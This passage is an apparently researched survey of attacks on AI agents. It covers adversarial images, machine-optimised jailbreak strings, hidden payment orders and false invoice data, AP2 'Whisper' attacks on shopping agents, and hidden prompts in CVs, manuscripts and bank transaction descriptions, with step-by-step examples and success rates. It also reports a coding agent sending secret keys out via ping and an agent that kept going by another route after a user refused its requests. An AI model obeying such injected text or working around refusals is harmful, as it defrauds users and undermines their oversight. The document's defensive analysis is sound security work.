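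Aichberger and colleagues fitted a single adversarial patch to three Llama models at once, and it worked at least 92% of the time on each. It did not transfer effectively to a fourth, Llama-3.2-90B-Vision, even though one of the original three was the instruction-tuned version of the same model. The researchers cite two earlier studies, led by Rylan Schaeffer and Javier Rando, that found similar limits.

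The attacker's goal probably explains much of the difference. To make a model mistake a panda for a dog, an attacker only has to shift the general meaning of the picture, which different models represent similarly. Getting a model to write 33 exact tokens depends much more on the details of its weights. The evidence is indirect because the studies also differ in their models and methods.

### Tests on recent commercial models

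Nie and colleagues tested their attack on ten commercial models without using any of those models to prepare the pictures. They altered each picture so that a model would describe it as if it were a different picture they had chosen. Another model then judged whether the descriptions of the altered and chosen pictures matched. The attack succeeded 77.1% of the time on average, including 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. Two attacks from 2025 averaged 2.1% and 0.6% on the same models, so tests with those older attacks would have made the models look almost immune.

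Halving ε cut the average attack success rate on six of the models from 81.4% to 47.7%. More reasoning did not reliably protect a model. On GPT-5.5, the success rate rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with extensive reasoning, perhaps because the model elaborated on its false perception instead of correcting it.

The researchers also asked models whether pictures contained unsafe content such as violence. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unsafe pictures before they were altered and 9.1% afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 65.7% before and 1.0% afterwards. A website that relied on these answers to decide what to publish would have published nearly all of the altered pictures. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) adds examples from GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, used through their ordinary browser interfaces, but these examples were selected, so they don't show how often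 the attack succeeds.

It remains unclear how often an altered picture could make the newest closed models issue a tool call chosen by an attacker. Nie and colleagues tested models without tools and measured their descriptions and verdicts. Han and colleagues measured browser actions, but their attacker used an open model's weights to prepare the pictures.

A false description can be enough to misdirect an agent. If a user asks for the blue kettle, an agent that sees a red kettle as blue may buy it without any instruction from the attacker. Still, the 77.1% figure is probably too high for agents. In Wu and colleagues' tests, 38% of GPT-4o's own captions followed the attacker, but only 19% of runs achieved the attacker's goal. The success rate fell to 10% when the model saw the picture only as a small part of a screenshot.

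### Machine-optimised text

Text is harder to alter gradually because it is made of discrete tokens. An attacker with the model's weights can instead use the gradient to estimate which token replacements would make the desired output more likely. A program tries a batch of these replacements, keeps the best and repeats. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used this method to produce strings that jailbroke several models, including some whose weights they did not have. Aichberger and colleagues cite later research by Xiaohan Fu and others in which similar obfuscated text made agents misuse their tools.

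The resulting strings are often gibberish. A reader would probably notice them, even without being able to tell what they were for, and software that looks for improbable text may also catch them. An altered photograph does not attract this attention. Attackers can also keep the text readable by having a language model rewrite ordinary sentences, as in the adaptive tests of injection defences.

Small changes to ordinary wording can also transfer between agents. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) collected 117 reworded requests that had led agents using Claude Haiku 4.5 or Opus 4.5 to do something unsafe, then gave each request to other agents three times. Two agents from the open EvoCUA series resisted better than the closed ones, but still did something unsafe at least once for 35% and 38% of the requests. The wording is in the user's own request, so these are not attacks by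 a stranger, but they show that agents can share a weakness to particular phrasing.

### Inputs with no instruction to find

A prompt injection in a web page may be invisible in a browser, but anyone who opens the page's source can read it. An altered picture may contain nothing that a person would recognise as an instruction. A moderator who examines the seller's photograph sees a kettle, and the seller can plausibly deny that the picture is anything more.

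Inspecting the input is therefore close to useless, but a person may still catch the attack by looking at the output. The program in Aichberger and colleagues' test was ordinary, readable code, so a user could have seen that it had nothing to do with the request. A click on the wrong kettle is easier to miss. Anyone who compared the violent pictures with the models' classifications would see the mistake at once, but websites use models so that nobody has to look at every picture.

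Software that searches for instructions has the same problem as the moderator. The captioner is a partial exception, because it turns the altered picture into words that a filter could check. Wu and colleagues tried several defences at this stage. Telling GPT-4o to trust the screenshot over the captions, and to ignore hostile instructions, made no difference. Paraphrasing the captions reduced the attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%. Having GPT-4o describe each picture separately, and overriding any caption that disagreed, cut the success rate almost to zero. That would be expensive on pages with many pictures, and an attacker could target GPT-4o's descriptions instead.

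Separating instructions from data would not protect an agent that buys a red kettle because an altered image makes it look blue, or one that pays a tampered invoice. Some defences instead look for traces of the alteration. Chen and colleagues built a detector that caught every corrupted prediction in a small test, and attackers who adapted to it could evade it only by giving up most of the damage their attacks caused. Results on agents are less encouraging. Han and colleagues found that three existing defences had limited effect on their attack, and that defences adapted to it reduced its success only when they also made the agents substantially worse at ordinary tasks. Blurring, cropping or recompressing screenshots might disrupt an attack, but Aichberger and colleagues warn that it could also stop an agent from reading the screen accurately. They suggest checking actions with a separate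 program that receives only the user's request and the proposed action, not the altered image.

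## Manipulated payments

A program executes a payment call regardless of why the model wrote it. Every payment has a payee, an amount, a purpose and a time. The user usually specifies some of these and leaves the agent to find the rest, so an attacker can falsify the information the agent finds. The table shows where each part comes from in four requests.

| Request | Payee | Amount | Purpose | Timing |
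|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Send Anna 40 euros for dinner now" | User, through a trusted contact list | User | User | User |
| "Pay the electricity bill in this file" | File | File | User | User |
| "Buy running shoes today for up to 150 euros" | Web page | Web page, up to the user's limit | User chooses the kind of product, web page influences which one | User |
| "Manage my cryptocurrency" | Market data | Market data | User, in outline | Market data |

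### One bill, tampered with in two ways

Take the household agent again, with its electricity bill for 156.90 euros.

Suppose first that an attacker adds a line to the bill in white text on a white background and changes nothing else. The line is an instruction to make a second payment of 400 euros to the attacker's account, described as an overdue deposit. The user can't see it, but the file reader extracts text of any colour, so the line enters the context with the rest of the bill. If the model obeys, it writes two payment calls: one that correctly pays the electricity company, and one whose payee, amount and purpose all come from the attacker.

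Now suppose the attacker changes only the account number on the bill. The model reads the bill and writes one payment call, for 156.90 euros, to the account printed on it. The agent has followed the user's instruction, and the amount, purpose and timing are what the user wanted, but the money goes to the attacker. The household may not find out until the electricity company sends a reminder.

A model that separated instructions from data perfectly would treat the hidden order as a remark in a document and make no second payment. But it would still pay the false account, because it would correctly treat the account number on the bill as data. A parameterised database query has the same limit, because it will store a false username just as it would a true one.

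Checking the user's permission could block the 400-euro payment, but it would not catch a false account number on the bill, because the user permitted payment to whatever account the bill gives. Only information from outside the bill, such as the account the household paid last month, can expose the false number. Even then, a company that had changed banks would look the same as a thief, so someone would have to ask the company.

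Researchers disagree on what to call attacks that use false data. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, lists "malicious data injection" separately from indirect prompt injection. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) treats its attacks as a new category of indirect prompt injection. These attacks disguise false data as something the agent has reason to trust, such as a record of where a text came from or the format of a tool's response. In real products, they made web agents, including Claude in Chrome, click the wrong things and let attackers run code through coding agents, including Codex and Claude Code. According to the paper, the attacks work because agents fail to isolate trusted data from untrusted data. Isolation would help against a forged tool response, but it would help less with the bill, because the user has told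 the agent to rely on the account number in it.

### Hidden payment orders on web pages

Attackers have used public websites to carry hidden payment orders like the one in the first bill. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published in mid-2026, describes a page that posed as documentation for a Python library. In off-screen text, the attacker told coding agents that they needed a $3 developer key to fix an error. The page accepted a card payment through Stripe or a transfer of about 0.0012 ether, then generated a fake key. The attacker repeated the demand in metadata meant for search engines, which some agents may treat as more reliable than ordinary text. The page also openly asked human visitors for the money. Zscaler traced ten software repositories to the same attacker, each linked to a similar site.

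Zscaler tested the page with an agent that could browse the web and make payments. It told the agent to help developers and decide for itself which tools to use. Zscaler tried 26 models in this agent, and four of them paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent ran in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit, because the researchers wanted to measure the largest possible exposure. They don't report how many times they ran each model, so a model that pays one time in ten could have been counted as either paying or not paying. The test shows that the attack can work, but it is weak evidence of how often agents in ordinary use would pay.

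Zscaler also sells protection against such pages, so it has a reason to make the threat look large. Its report ends with the detection name its own platform uses for them. However, it did report that 22 of the 26 models didn't pay.

There is no evidence that any agent outside the sandbox paid through the attacker's wallet. Zscaler found only larger payments there, perhaps from earlier scams, and SC Media reports that none was for the 0.0012 ether the page requested. Losses by card remain possible because nobody has reported what the Stripe link received, though a person rather than an agent could have made any such payments. The OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, a summary written by software, nevertheless describes "financial losses" and classes the harm as realised. The headline of Paganini (2026), *Hidden Web Prompts Trick AI Agents Into Sending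 Money*, can give the same impression.

Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attackers may have kept the sums small to avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' spending limits. This is plausible, but a test without a spending limit couldn't show whether it's true. A limit on each payment would reduce the loss from one attack but wouldn't stop a $3 payment.

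Zscaler's second test used a fake site for DeBank, a cryptocurrency portfolio tracker, and asked agents which sites they trusted. GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it had other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when the fake was its only source. When the agent also had the official site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. An independent record of the electricity company's account would help in the same way.

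### What a signed payment proves

Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in 2025 to let agents pay merchants securely. Its *Security and Privacy Considerations* assumes that "preventing prompt injection attacks is infeasible" and treats every agent as a potential attacker. AP2 is therefore designed to limit the damage a manipulated agent can do.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the current version, which relies on mandates, or digitally signed records of what someone has authorised. A digital signature lets anyone check that the holder of a particular secret key signed a document and that nobody has changed it since. A Checkout Mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a Payment Mandate shows the companies handling the payment what the agent may pay. Mandates can be "closed", covering one exact purchase, or "open", setting limits for a purchase the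 agent has yet to find.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, set out the process for a user who is present. In outline:

1. The agent assembles a cart, and the merchant signs a checkout with its contents and price.
2. The agent drafts both mandates. Each includes a hash of the signed checkout, a short code that would almost certainly be different if anyone altered the checkout.
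3. A "trusted surface", a screen run without a language model, shows the mandates to the user. If the user approves, the surface starts the signing.
4. The credential provider, which holds the user's payment methods, checks the Payment Mandate and issues a token for the payment.
5. The merchant compares the Checkout Mandate with the checkout it signed and has its payment processor take the money.

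A user who will be absent approves open mandates in advance. These can specify allowed payees, a range of amounts and an expiry date. The agent later signs the closed mandates with its own key, and the merchant and credential provider check that the purchase is within the user's limits.

Write k for a checkout and H(k) for its hash. The checks establish that

H(k charged) = H(k signed),

and that someone with the right key authorised the signed checkout. They don't compare it with the checkout the agent would have assembled if the merchant's product descriptions had been honest. AP2 can therefore detect a thief who alters a cart after the user signs, but a merchant who misleads the agent beforehand gets a valid signature on the wrong purchase.

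Aviv and colleagues reach the same conclusion about signatures. They list 48 threats to AP2 and rate eight as high-risk in at least one kind of deployment. They demonstrated those eight on a system they built, because no complete public deployment was available.

### Whisper attacks

In September 2026, Louck, Dvir and Stulman measured how easily a merchant could mislead an AP2 shopping agent in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*. They built on *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on a working AP2 prototype. They ran AP2's sample code unchanged, gave the attacker control of a merchant's product descriptions, and tested three attacks, each on a different part of a purchase.

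| Attack | What the merchant's text does | Success rate | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vault Whisper | Orders the agent to look up another customer's payment methods | 90% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Branded Whisper | Orders the agent to change the cart, for example by adding an item | 56% of 50 scenarios | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Selection Whisper | Makes a false claim that favours a more expensive product | 73.3% of 90 scenarios | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |

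Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper resemble the hidden order on the bill. Selection Whisper resembles the false account number, because it contains no instruction. Suppose a user asks for a kettle and a shop lists two that fit the request. The cheaper kettle is falsely described as discontinued and the more expensive one as its successor, so the agent picks the more expensive one. The merchant signs a checkout with the correct product and price, and the user sees it on the trusted surface, approves it and pays. Every signature is valid, even though the false description led to the purchase.

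The 73.3% figure is the share of scenarios in which the agent recommended the more expensive product. In the setting Louck and colleagues tested, a user would still have to approve the purchase. Someone who remembered seeing a cheaper kettle might object, but nothing on the trusted surface would show that the stock claim was false. The headline rates also come from attacks the researchers had improved. Rewording raised the success rate from 32% to 90% for Vault Whisper and from 14% to 56% for Branded Whisper. Selection Whisper succeeded only 23.3% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the model used for the other two attacks.

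Across 17 Google models, Selection Whisper's success rate ranged from 23.3% to 73.3%. It was 41.1% on GPT-5.5 and 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which sometimes checked availability with the merchant or suggested another product. Training a model to resist injected instructions may not teach it to do this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed explicit instructions to promote a product in 7 of 90 scenarios but acted on false claims in 9 of 32. The scenarios differed, so the comparison is rough.

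Google's own consumer assistant also responded differently to the same sentence depending on where it came from. It rejected the strongest false claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat, but followed it in all twelve trials when the assistant retrieved it from a web page. It never recommended the more expensive product when the page contained no false claim. The samples are small, but the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

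Louck and colleagues propose a set of checks outside the model, called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection):

- The wallet identifies the customer from the login session, so the agent can't request somebody else's payment methods.
- A program compares every item and price in the cart with what the merchant displayed, checks the total, and requires the payee to be the merchant that displayed the product.
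- If the user has set no budget and the agent chooses something dearer than the cheapest match, the program asks the user to confirm.

The first two checks blocked Vault Whisper and Branded Whisper without rejecting any legitimate purchases in the tests. But they accepted all 68 carts from Selection Whisper, because each contained a real product at its displayed price.

The confirmation rule flagged all 68. This is weak evidence of how well it would detect other attacks, because the rule checks for a higher price and every promoted product in the test cost more than the alternative. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a more expensive product without a stated budget, but none of the eight with one. The rule treats a budget as approval, so a merchant could presumably steer the agent to anything within the budget without triggering a confirmation. It also misses products promoted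 at the lowest price, and it works only if the user reads the confirmation question.

AP2's existing limits can stop some of the other manipulations. In tests of attacks that used false claims to corrupt carts, a list of allowed payees blocked all 634 redirected payments, and a limit at the requested price blocked all 534 inflated ones. All 597 unrequested extras passed the price limit because they didn't change the total. But the sample agent for purchases with the user present leaves these limits empty, so developers who start from it have to add them.

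Google has accepted the Vault Whisper report as a moderate-severity bug. Louck and colleagues separately reported the attacks that use false claims, and those reports were still under review when they wrote.

### Agents that trade

A trading agent gets more of the details of each payment from outside sources than a shopping agent does. *SoK*, a survey of agents in commerce and finance (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), describes how attackers can hide instructions in news articles, social media posts, token names and blockchain transaction memos. Messages from other agents can also carry injections, and a compromised agent may pass them on.

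False market data can manipulate an agent without containing any instructions. If a compromised tool reports the wrong price, the agent may decide to make a bad trade. The tool can also change the order after the agent has made a sound decision, in which case the model's output is correct and the attacker is exploiting the agent's trust in the tool. Mao and colleagues distinguish these attacks because they need different defences. Comparing several sources may reveal a false price, while detecting an altered order requires comparing the executed transaction with the one the agent intended.

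An attacker can also keep each error small. Suppose a manipulated price feed costs an agent 0.2% on every $1,000 trade. Each trade loses $2, so 500 trades lose $1,000. A check on individual trades could miss this, so Mao and colleagues recommend monitoring over a longer period.

Attackers can exploit a trade's timing even when the agent has correct data and makes a sensible decision. In a sandwich attack, someone sees the agent's purchase waiting to enter a public blockchain, buys first to push up the price, and sells once the agent has bought. The agent can limit how far the price may move before its trade fails. A tighter limit protects better but causes more trades to fail in a volatile market.

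Even if each agent stays within its spending limits, agents built on similar models could together cause a crash by all trading on the same fake news. Mao and colleagues based their survey on published research, protocol documents and incident reports, and describe some attack routes as speculative, so the survey is better evidence of how trading agents could fail than of how often they do.

### Reversible payments and final transfers

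Cards give the payer some protection before and after a payment. According to *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), a card issuer can give an agent a credential limited to a particular merchant, amount and period, and check those limits before any money moves. Later, the cardholder can dispute the payment, and a successful chargeback takes the money back from the merchant.

On a public blockchain, the program that controls a token enforces only what the wallet signed. You et al. examined x402, a Coinbase protocol that agents use to pay for online resources, usually in stablecoins (tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar). In the protocol's most common form, the signature fixes the payee, amount and time window but not the order. The token's program therefore does not enforce which order a payment is for, and payments for two orders at the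 same price can look identical on the blockchain. Including a hash of the order's terms in the signed data fixes this.

You et al. found that 98.7% of a sample of 26,653 such payments used a method that let anyone holding the signature submit the payment. The risk is limited because the holder couldn't change the payee or the amount. But if the agent had already taken the payee from a false invoice, the signature would protect the transfer to the thief.

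Who bears the loss depends partly on whether the law counts the payment as authorised. In the United States, the Truth in Lending Act limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. It treats use as unauthorised only if the person using the card had no actual, implied or apparent authority. A user who gave an agent the card and told it to pay a bill may therefore struggle to rely on that limit, even if the account number it paid was false.

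AP2's designers intend the mandates and receipts as evidence in disputes, but the protocol doesn't cover how to resolve those disputes. After a Selection Whisper attack, this evidence would probably favour the merchant, because it would show that the user approved the product at the price charged but might not include the false stock claim. Massar adds in *Agentic Protocol Fragility* that returns and chargebacks often come weeks or months after the purchase, when the original session has closed. Mao and colleagues find that liability is hard to assign when different companies supply the model, the agent software and the tools.

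An ordinary blockchain transfer has no card issuer to refund it, so the wallet's owner usually bears the loss unless the recipient returns the money. Most of the tokens taken from Grok's wallet were reportedly returned. Under the rules of the Freysa game, whoever got the model to release the pot could keep it. Some blockchain systems hold money in escrow before releasing it to the merchant, which leaves time to intervene. Coinbase's Commerce Payments Protocol supports this, but it handled only 0.5% of the payments in You and colleagues' sample.

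The form of payment an agent uses can matter as much as the mandate that authorizes it. AP2's roadmap includes real-time bank transfers and digital currencies, which are generally harder to reverse than card payments.

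## Manipulated approvals and access decisions

Employers, scientific conferences and IT departments can let a model's output determine their decisions, as the shop does with refunds. The model reads a submission and returns a score or an approval, and a program or a busy person acts on it.

In approval and access decisions, the person under review supplies the evidence, so an attacker always has a way into the model's context. A household can keep its bill-paying agent away from strangers' email, but a recruiter's model has to read a CV to assess it. The verdict depends on the model's parameters, the recruiter's instructions and the CV, and the applicant controls the CV. An applicant who guesses which model the recruiter uses may also be able to test several versions of the CV on it before sending one.

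Honest applicants also write to impress, so influencing a decision isn't necessarily an attack. In *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*, a survey of AI in scientific publishing, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) call it manipulation when a verdict shifts without a matching improvement in the evidence. They add that a changed score alone doesn't show whether the cause was manipulation or clearer writing.

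### From a CV to an interview

David C's example of a CV with hidden text is hypothetical. Suppose the recruiter's software invites everyone who scores at least 7 out of 10 to an interview.

1. The recruiter instructs the model to score how well each CV meets the job's requirements.
2. An unqualified applicant adds a line in white text on a white background, telling the model to approve the CV.
3. The software extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and puts it in the context.
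4. The model writes 9, where it would otherwise have written 4.
5. The scheduling program compares 9 with 7 and sends an invitation.

An interview will probably expose the applicant, but if the number of interviews is fixed, a better candidate has missed out on one and will never learn why.

The applicant could also just claim a degree that he doesn't have. Like the false account number on the electricity bill, this claim contains no instruction for a model to resist, and only the university can confirm whether it's true.

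### Hidden text in scientific manuscripts

In July 2025 *Nikkei Asia* reported that researchers had hidden instructions to AI reviewers in papers on arXiv, a site where scientists post manuscripts, often before peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) reports 18 such papers, found by searching for typical phrases. Ten contained instructions to write a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both. The other three contained a review outline for the model to follow, with impressive strengths and only trivial weaknesses. Many of the instructions were nearly identical, which suggests that authors copied them from one another.

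One author planned to withdraw a paper, while another defended the text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules by using AI. Lin finds this defense hard to believe, because a trap would work without benefiting the author. For instance, the text could contain an instruction to review a different paper.

It's unclear whether these prompts worked. When *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one, the model ignored the request to leave out negatives. Its review was positive, but it also rated the paper highly without the hidden text. In Lin's test, hidden prompts made no difference when the user explicitly asked for criticism. More careful attacks have done better, and Lin cites one experiment that raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But Wang and colleagues point out that a higher score from a model doesn't show that a conference would have decided differently. Lin found no hidden prompts in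 published, peer-reviewed papers, though authors could have removed them after review.

The best field evidence comes from ICML, a large machine-learning conference, which assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to a policy that forbade language models. All of them had agreed to it. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers caught reviewers who used one anyway. The organisers hid a line in every submitted PDF instructing any model that read it to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was below one in ten billion.

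The organisers found 795 offending reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people. A person checked every case, and the conference rejected 497 papers linked to those reviewers. So hidden text in a manuscript reaches models that write real reviews, and hundreds of reviewers submitted the output without removing the planted phrases.

The 795 reviews don't give an attack success rate, because nobody knows how many other reviewers used a model and weren't caught. The method was also public for almost all of the review period. In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. But it is probably easier to make a model include a harmless phrase than to make it praise a bad paper, so these results are weak evidence about whether a hidden instruction can change a review's verdict.

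Lin suggests that journals compare the text software extracts from a file with the text it recognises in an image of the page. A mismatch would expose white or microscopic text, but not visible text that sways the model. Another conference, AAAI, added an AI-written review to every paper from 2026 but left out scores. People still make the final decision, although a misleading review could affect it.

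### Advertisements, support tickets and code

In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described a scam page that sold "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented comments. It contained 24 hidden injections aimed at a model that reviews advertisements. In some of them, the attacker claimed that a compliance team had already validated the advertisement. The attacker shrank text to zero size, placed it off screen, and used a script to add more after the page had loaded. The attacker presumably didn't know how the reviewing system would read the page and needed only one version to work.

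Unit 42 calls this the first real-world bypass of AI advertisement review in a heading, but writes below it that the team knows of no confirmed success against a deployed advertisement checker. The page is therefore good evidence that scammers try this, but it doesn't show that an advertising company approved anything because of it.

The evidence on hiring and customer support systems has a similar limit. Khodayari and colleagues found web pages with instructions aimed at both, but their tests with page summaries cannot show whether anyone gained an interview or a refund.

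Agents that review code must read files that strangers may have written. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, through an instruction hidden in a code file. The agent read secret keys and sent them to the attacker using `ping`, a command normally used for checking whether another computer responds. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had mistakenly let `ping` run without approval. The paper names no victim. The attack stole data and did not change a verdict on the code, but an agent reviewing code would also be exposed to instructions hidden in code files.

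### An access request

Access decisions carry a further risk because the agent that makes them needs powers that the people requesting access don't have. For example, a hypothetical IT agent with administrator rights reads support tickets and can change the company's directory, which records who may open which files. Its instructions allow access to the payroll folder only if the payroll manager has agreed. A contractor can file tickets but can't change the directory.

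1. The contractor files a ticket asking for access to the payroll folder and writes that the manager agreed by phone.
2. The application adds the ticket to the agent's context.
3. The model looks for the manager's agreement, finds the contractor's sentence and treats the condition as met. It writes a call that adds the contractor to the payroll group.
4. The directory checks whether the agent has permission to change the group. It does, so the directory makes the change.
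5. The contractor opens the folder.

The agent is a confused deputy. The directory checked the agent's authority, but nothing checked whether someone entitled to give the contractor access to the folder had approved it. The ticket may contain a lie and no hidden instruction. Unlike a single payment, the change has a continuing effect, because the contractor can return to the folder without the agent until someone removes him from the group.

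David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. If P(x) is the set of things that x may do, the agent handling this ticket could do only what lies in

P(agent) ∩ P(contractor).

The contractor isn't allowed to change the directory, so the call in step 4 would fail. But every honest request would fail too, because people request access they don't already have. Someone with the authority to grant access has to approve the change. The application could ask the manager directly and make the change only after she approves it from her own account. The model could still sort the tickets and prepare the requests. This would also satisfy a condition in *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* that outside content must not be able to expand permissions on its own.

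Taken literally, the same rule forbids a model from approving CVs automatically. An applicant has no authority to approve his own interview, so a model that has just read his CV shouldn't have that authority either.

### When the approver sees only the agent's description

Asking the manager to confirm a request helps only if she sees more than the agent's account of it. Suppose the agent produces an action a and a description s, both from f(θ, c). The manager reads s, and if she agrees, the software executes a. An attacker with enough influence over c can try to make the agent produce a harmful action with a harmless description. The manager's confirmation then depends on the same output it is meant to check.

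The description can mislead her even if the model is trying to be accurate. A summary such as "payroll access, agreed by phone" makes the contractor's claim look like the agent's finding.

The application can avoid some of this by displaying the action, including the exact account and folder, directly from the call it's about to execute. But exact details may not be enough. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to check supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. An injection in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and the file has an ordinary name. To see the problem, the user has to know what went into the file several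 steps earlier.

### How often people approve

People approve many requests that they have good reason to refuse, even when the descriptions are honest. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that had to decide on every action, 34 people approved 96 of 238 excessive requests, or 40%.

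The approval rate depended heavily on the action. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, while only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Many users might welcome the phone call, and excluding it lowers the rate to 32%.

A second group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each rule, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140. When the assistant asked, they approved 67% of its excessive requests. Their own rules determined which requests they saw, so this rate isn't directly comparable with the first group's 40%. But they stopped fewer excessive actions overall, 40% compared with the first group's 60%. Participants in all the groups reported feeling in control.

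No attacker took part in Yan's study, and no real account was at risk. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested 303 people with agents that an attacker had compromised. In one of nine scenarios, an agent helped participants choose a job candidate, and a hidden note in a résumé biased its advice. Across the study, only 8.6% of participants perceived an attack and 2.7% correctly identified it, although 75% had said they were confident they could perceive AI risks. Technical experts often did worse than others, apparently because they paid attention to how the agent worked rather than what it told them.

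In practice, many users stop reading approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving damage to files by agents and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, a setting some users switch on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they don't show how often approval prevents damage.

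A long record of approvals is poor evidence that a user trusts an agent. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, users may approve requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Users often had to choose between frequent approval requests and automatic review by a model, which gave them little explanation or control. Automatic review means fewer interruptions, but it replaces the user's decision with another model's, which an attacker may also be able to influence.

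### Information that improves decisions

Hossain and colleagues tested how much better people decide when they have evidence that doesn't come from the agent. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved (%) | Legitimate requests approved (%) | Median time per decision (seconds) |
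|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0 | 91.7 | 16.3 |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3 | 90.0 | 23.4 |
| The exact details, the user's original restrictions and a log of every step | 32.5 | 87.5 | 38.6 |
| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2 | 85.8 | 33.2 |

The extra facts came from a monitor that recorded the agent's calls, not from the agent's account of them. In the invoice example, the last screen showed the user that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and was about to go to the auditor. The user then had to judge whether that broke the restriction.

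Most of the improvement came from adding facts. Linking them may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the likely effect ranged from 20 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals to 4 points more. The researchers call their analysis exploratory because they had not registered it in advance. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests whether or not the facts were linked.

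Better information takes time to read, and people still approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests even with the best screen. Reviewers also depend on the monitor to warn them of violations. In a separate test without participants, it detected 89% of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have had no warning of the rest.

Unsafe requests are presumably much rarer in ordinary work than in this study, which makes the reviewer's job harder. Suppose one request in 1,000 is unsafe and people decide as they did with the best screen, refusing 76% of unsafe requests and 14% of legitimate ones. They would refuse more than 180 legitimate requests for every unsafe one they stopped. Few people would keep refusing that many legitimate requests for long, and someone who started approving requests more readily would also let more attacks through.

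Reserving the most demanding checks for actions that are hard to undo can limit the burden. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts should show whether the user could reverse an action, and add a stronger warning or a further confirmation if they couldn't. Li and colleagues found that effective warnings interrupt the user's work and are quick to verify. Some of their other warnings backfired because participants took them as a sign of openness and trusted the agent more.

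The choice of approver also matters. An administrator who receives the contractor's request would have to investigate whether the payroll manager agreed by phone, but the manager already knows.

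## Manipulated text that people rely on

An attacker can do harm through an agent's output even if no software executes it, as long as a person believes it. How readily people believe a text usually depends on who displays it. A message in a bank's app or a post from a company's account looks like the organization's own words, even when a stranger supplied part of the agent's context.

People seem to extend their trust in a bank to its chatbot. In March 2026 the Dutch online bank bunq published a survey whose main finding is its title, *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026). Bunq has its own assistant to promote, so the figure deserves some caution, but it is unsurprising that people trust a bank's AI more. About five weeks later, a security firm described how an outsider could exploit that trust for two cents.

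### A two-cent transfer

Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, describe a test by their firm, Blue41. Bunq's customers can ask the assistant about their accounts, and it reads their transaction records to answer. Each record includes a description, which the sender of the payment writes. The attack went roughly like this:

1. The attacker sends the customer €0.02 and puts an injection in the description.
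2. The customer later asks the assistant for a list of recent transactions.
3. The assistant retrieves the records, so the attacker's text enters the context along with the customer's real payments.
4. The model writes a reply containing a phishing message, which tries to trick the customer into giving something away. In the test it looked like a request from the bank to confirm the customer's identity again.

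This message appeared inside the bank's app, whereas an ordinary phishing email comes from outside the bank and a careful reader may notice the odd address. The message could also mention the customer's real transactions, which the model had in its context even though the attacker had never seen them.

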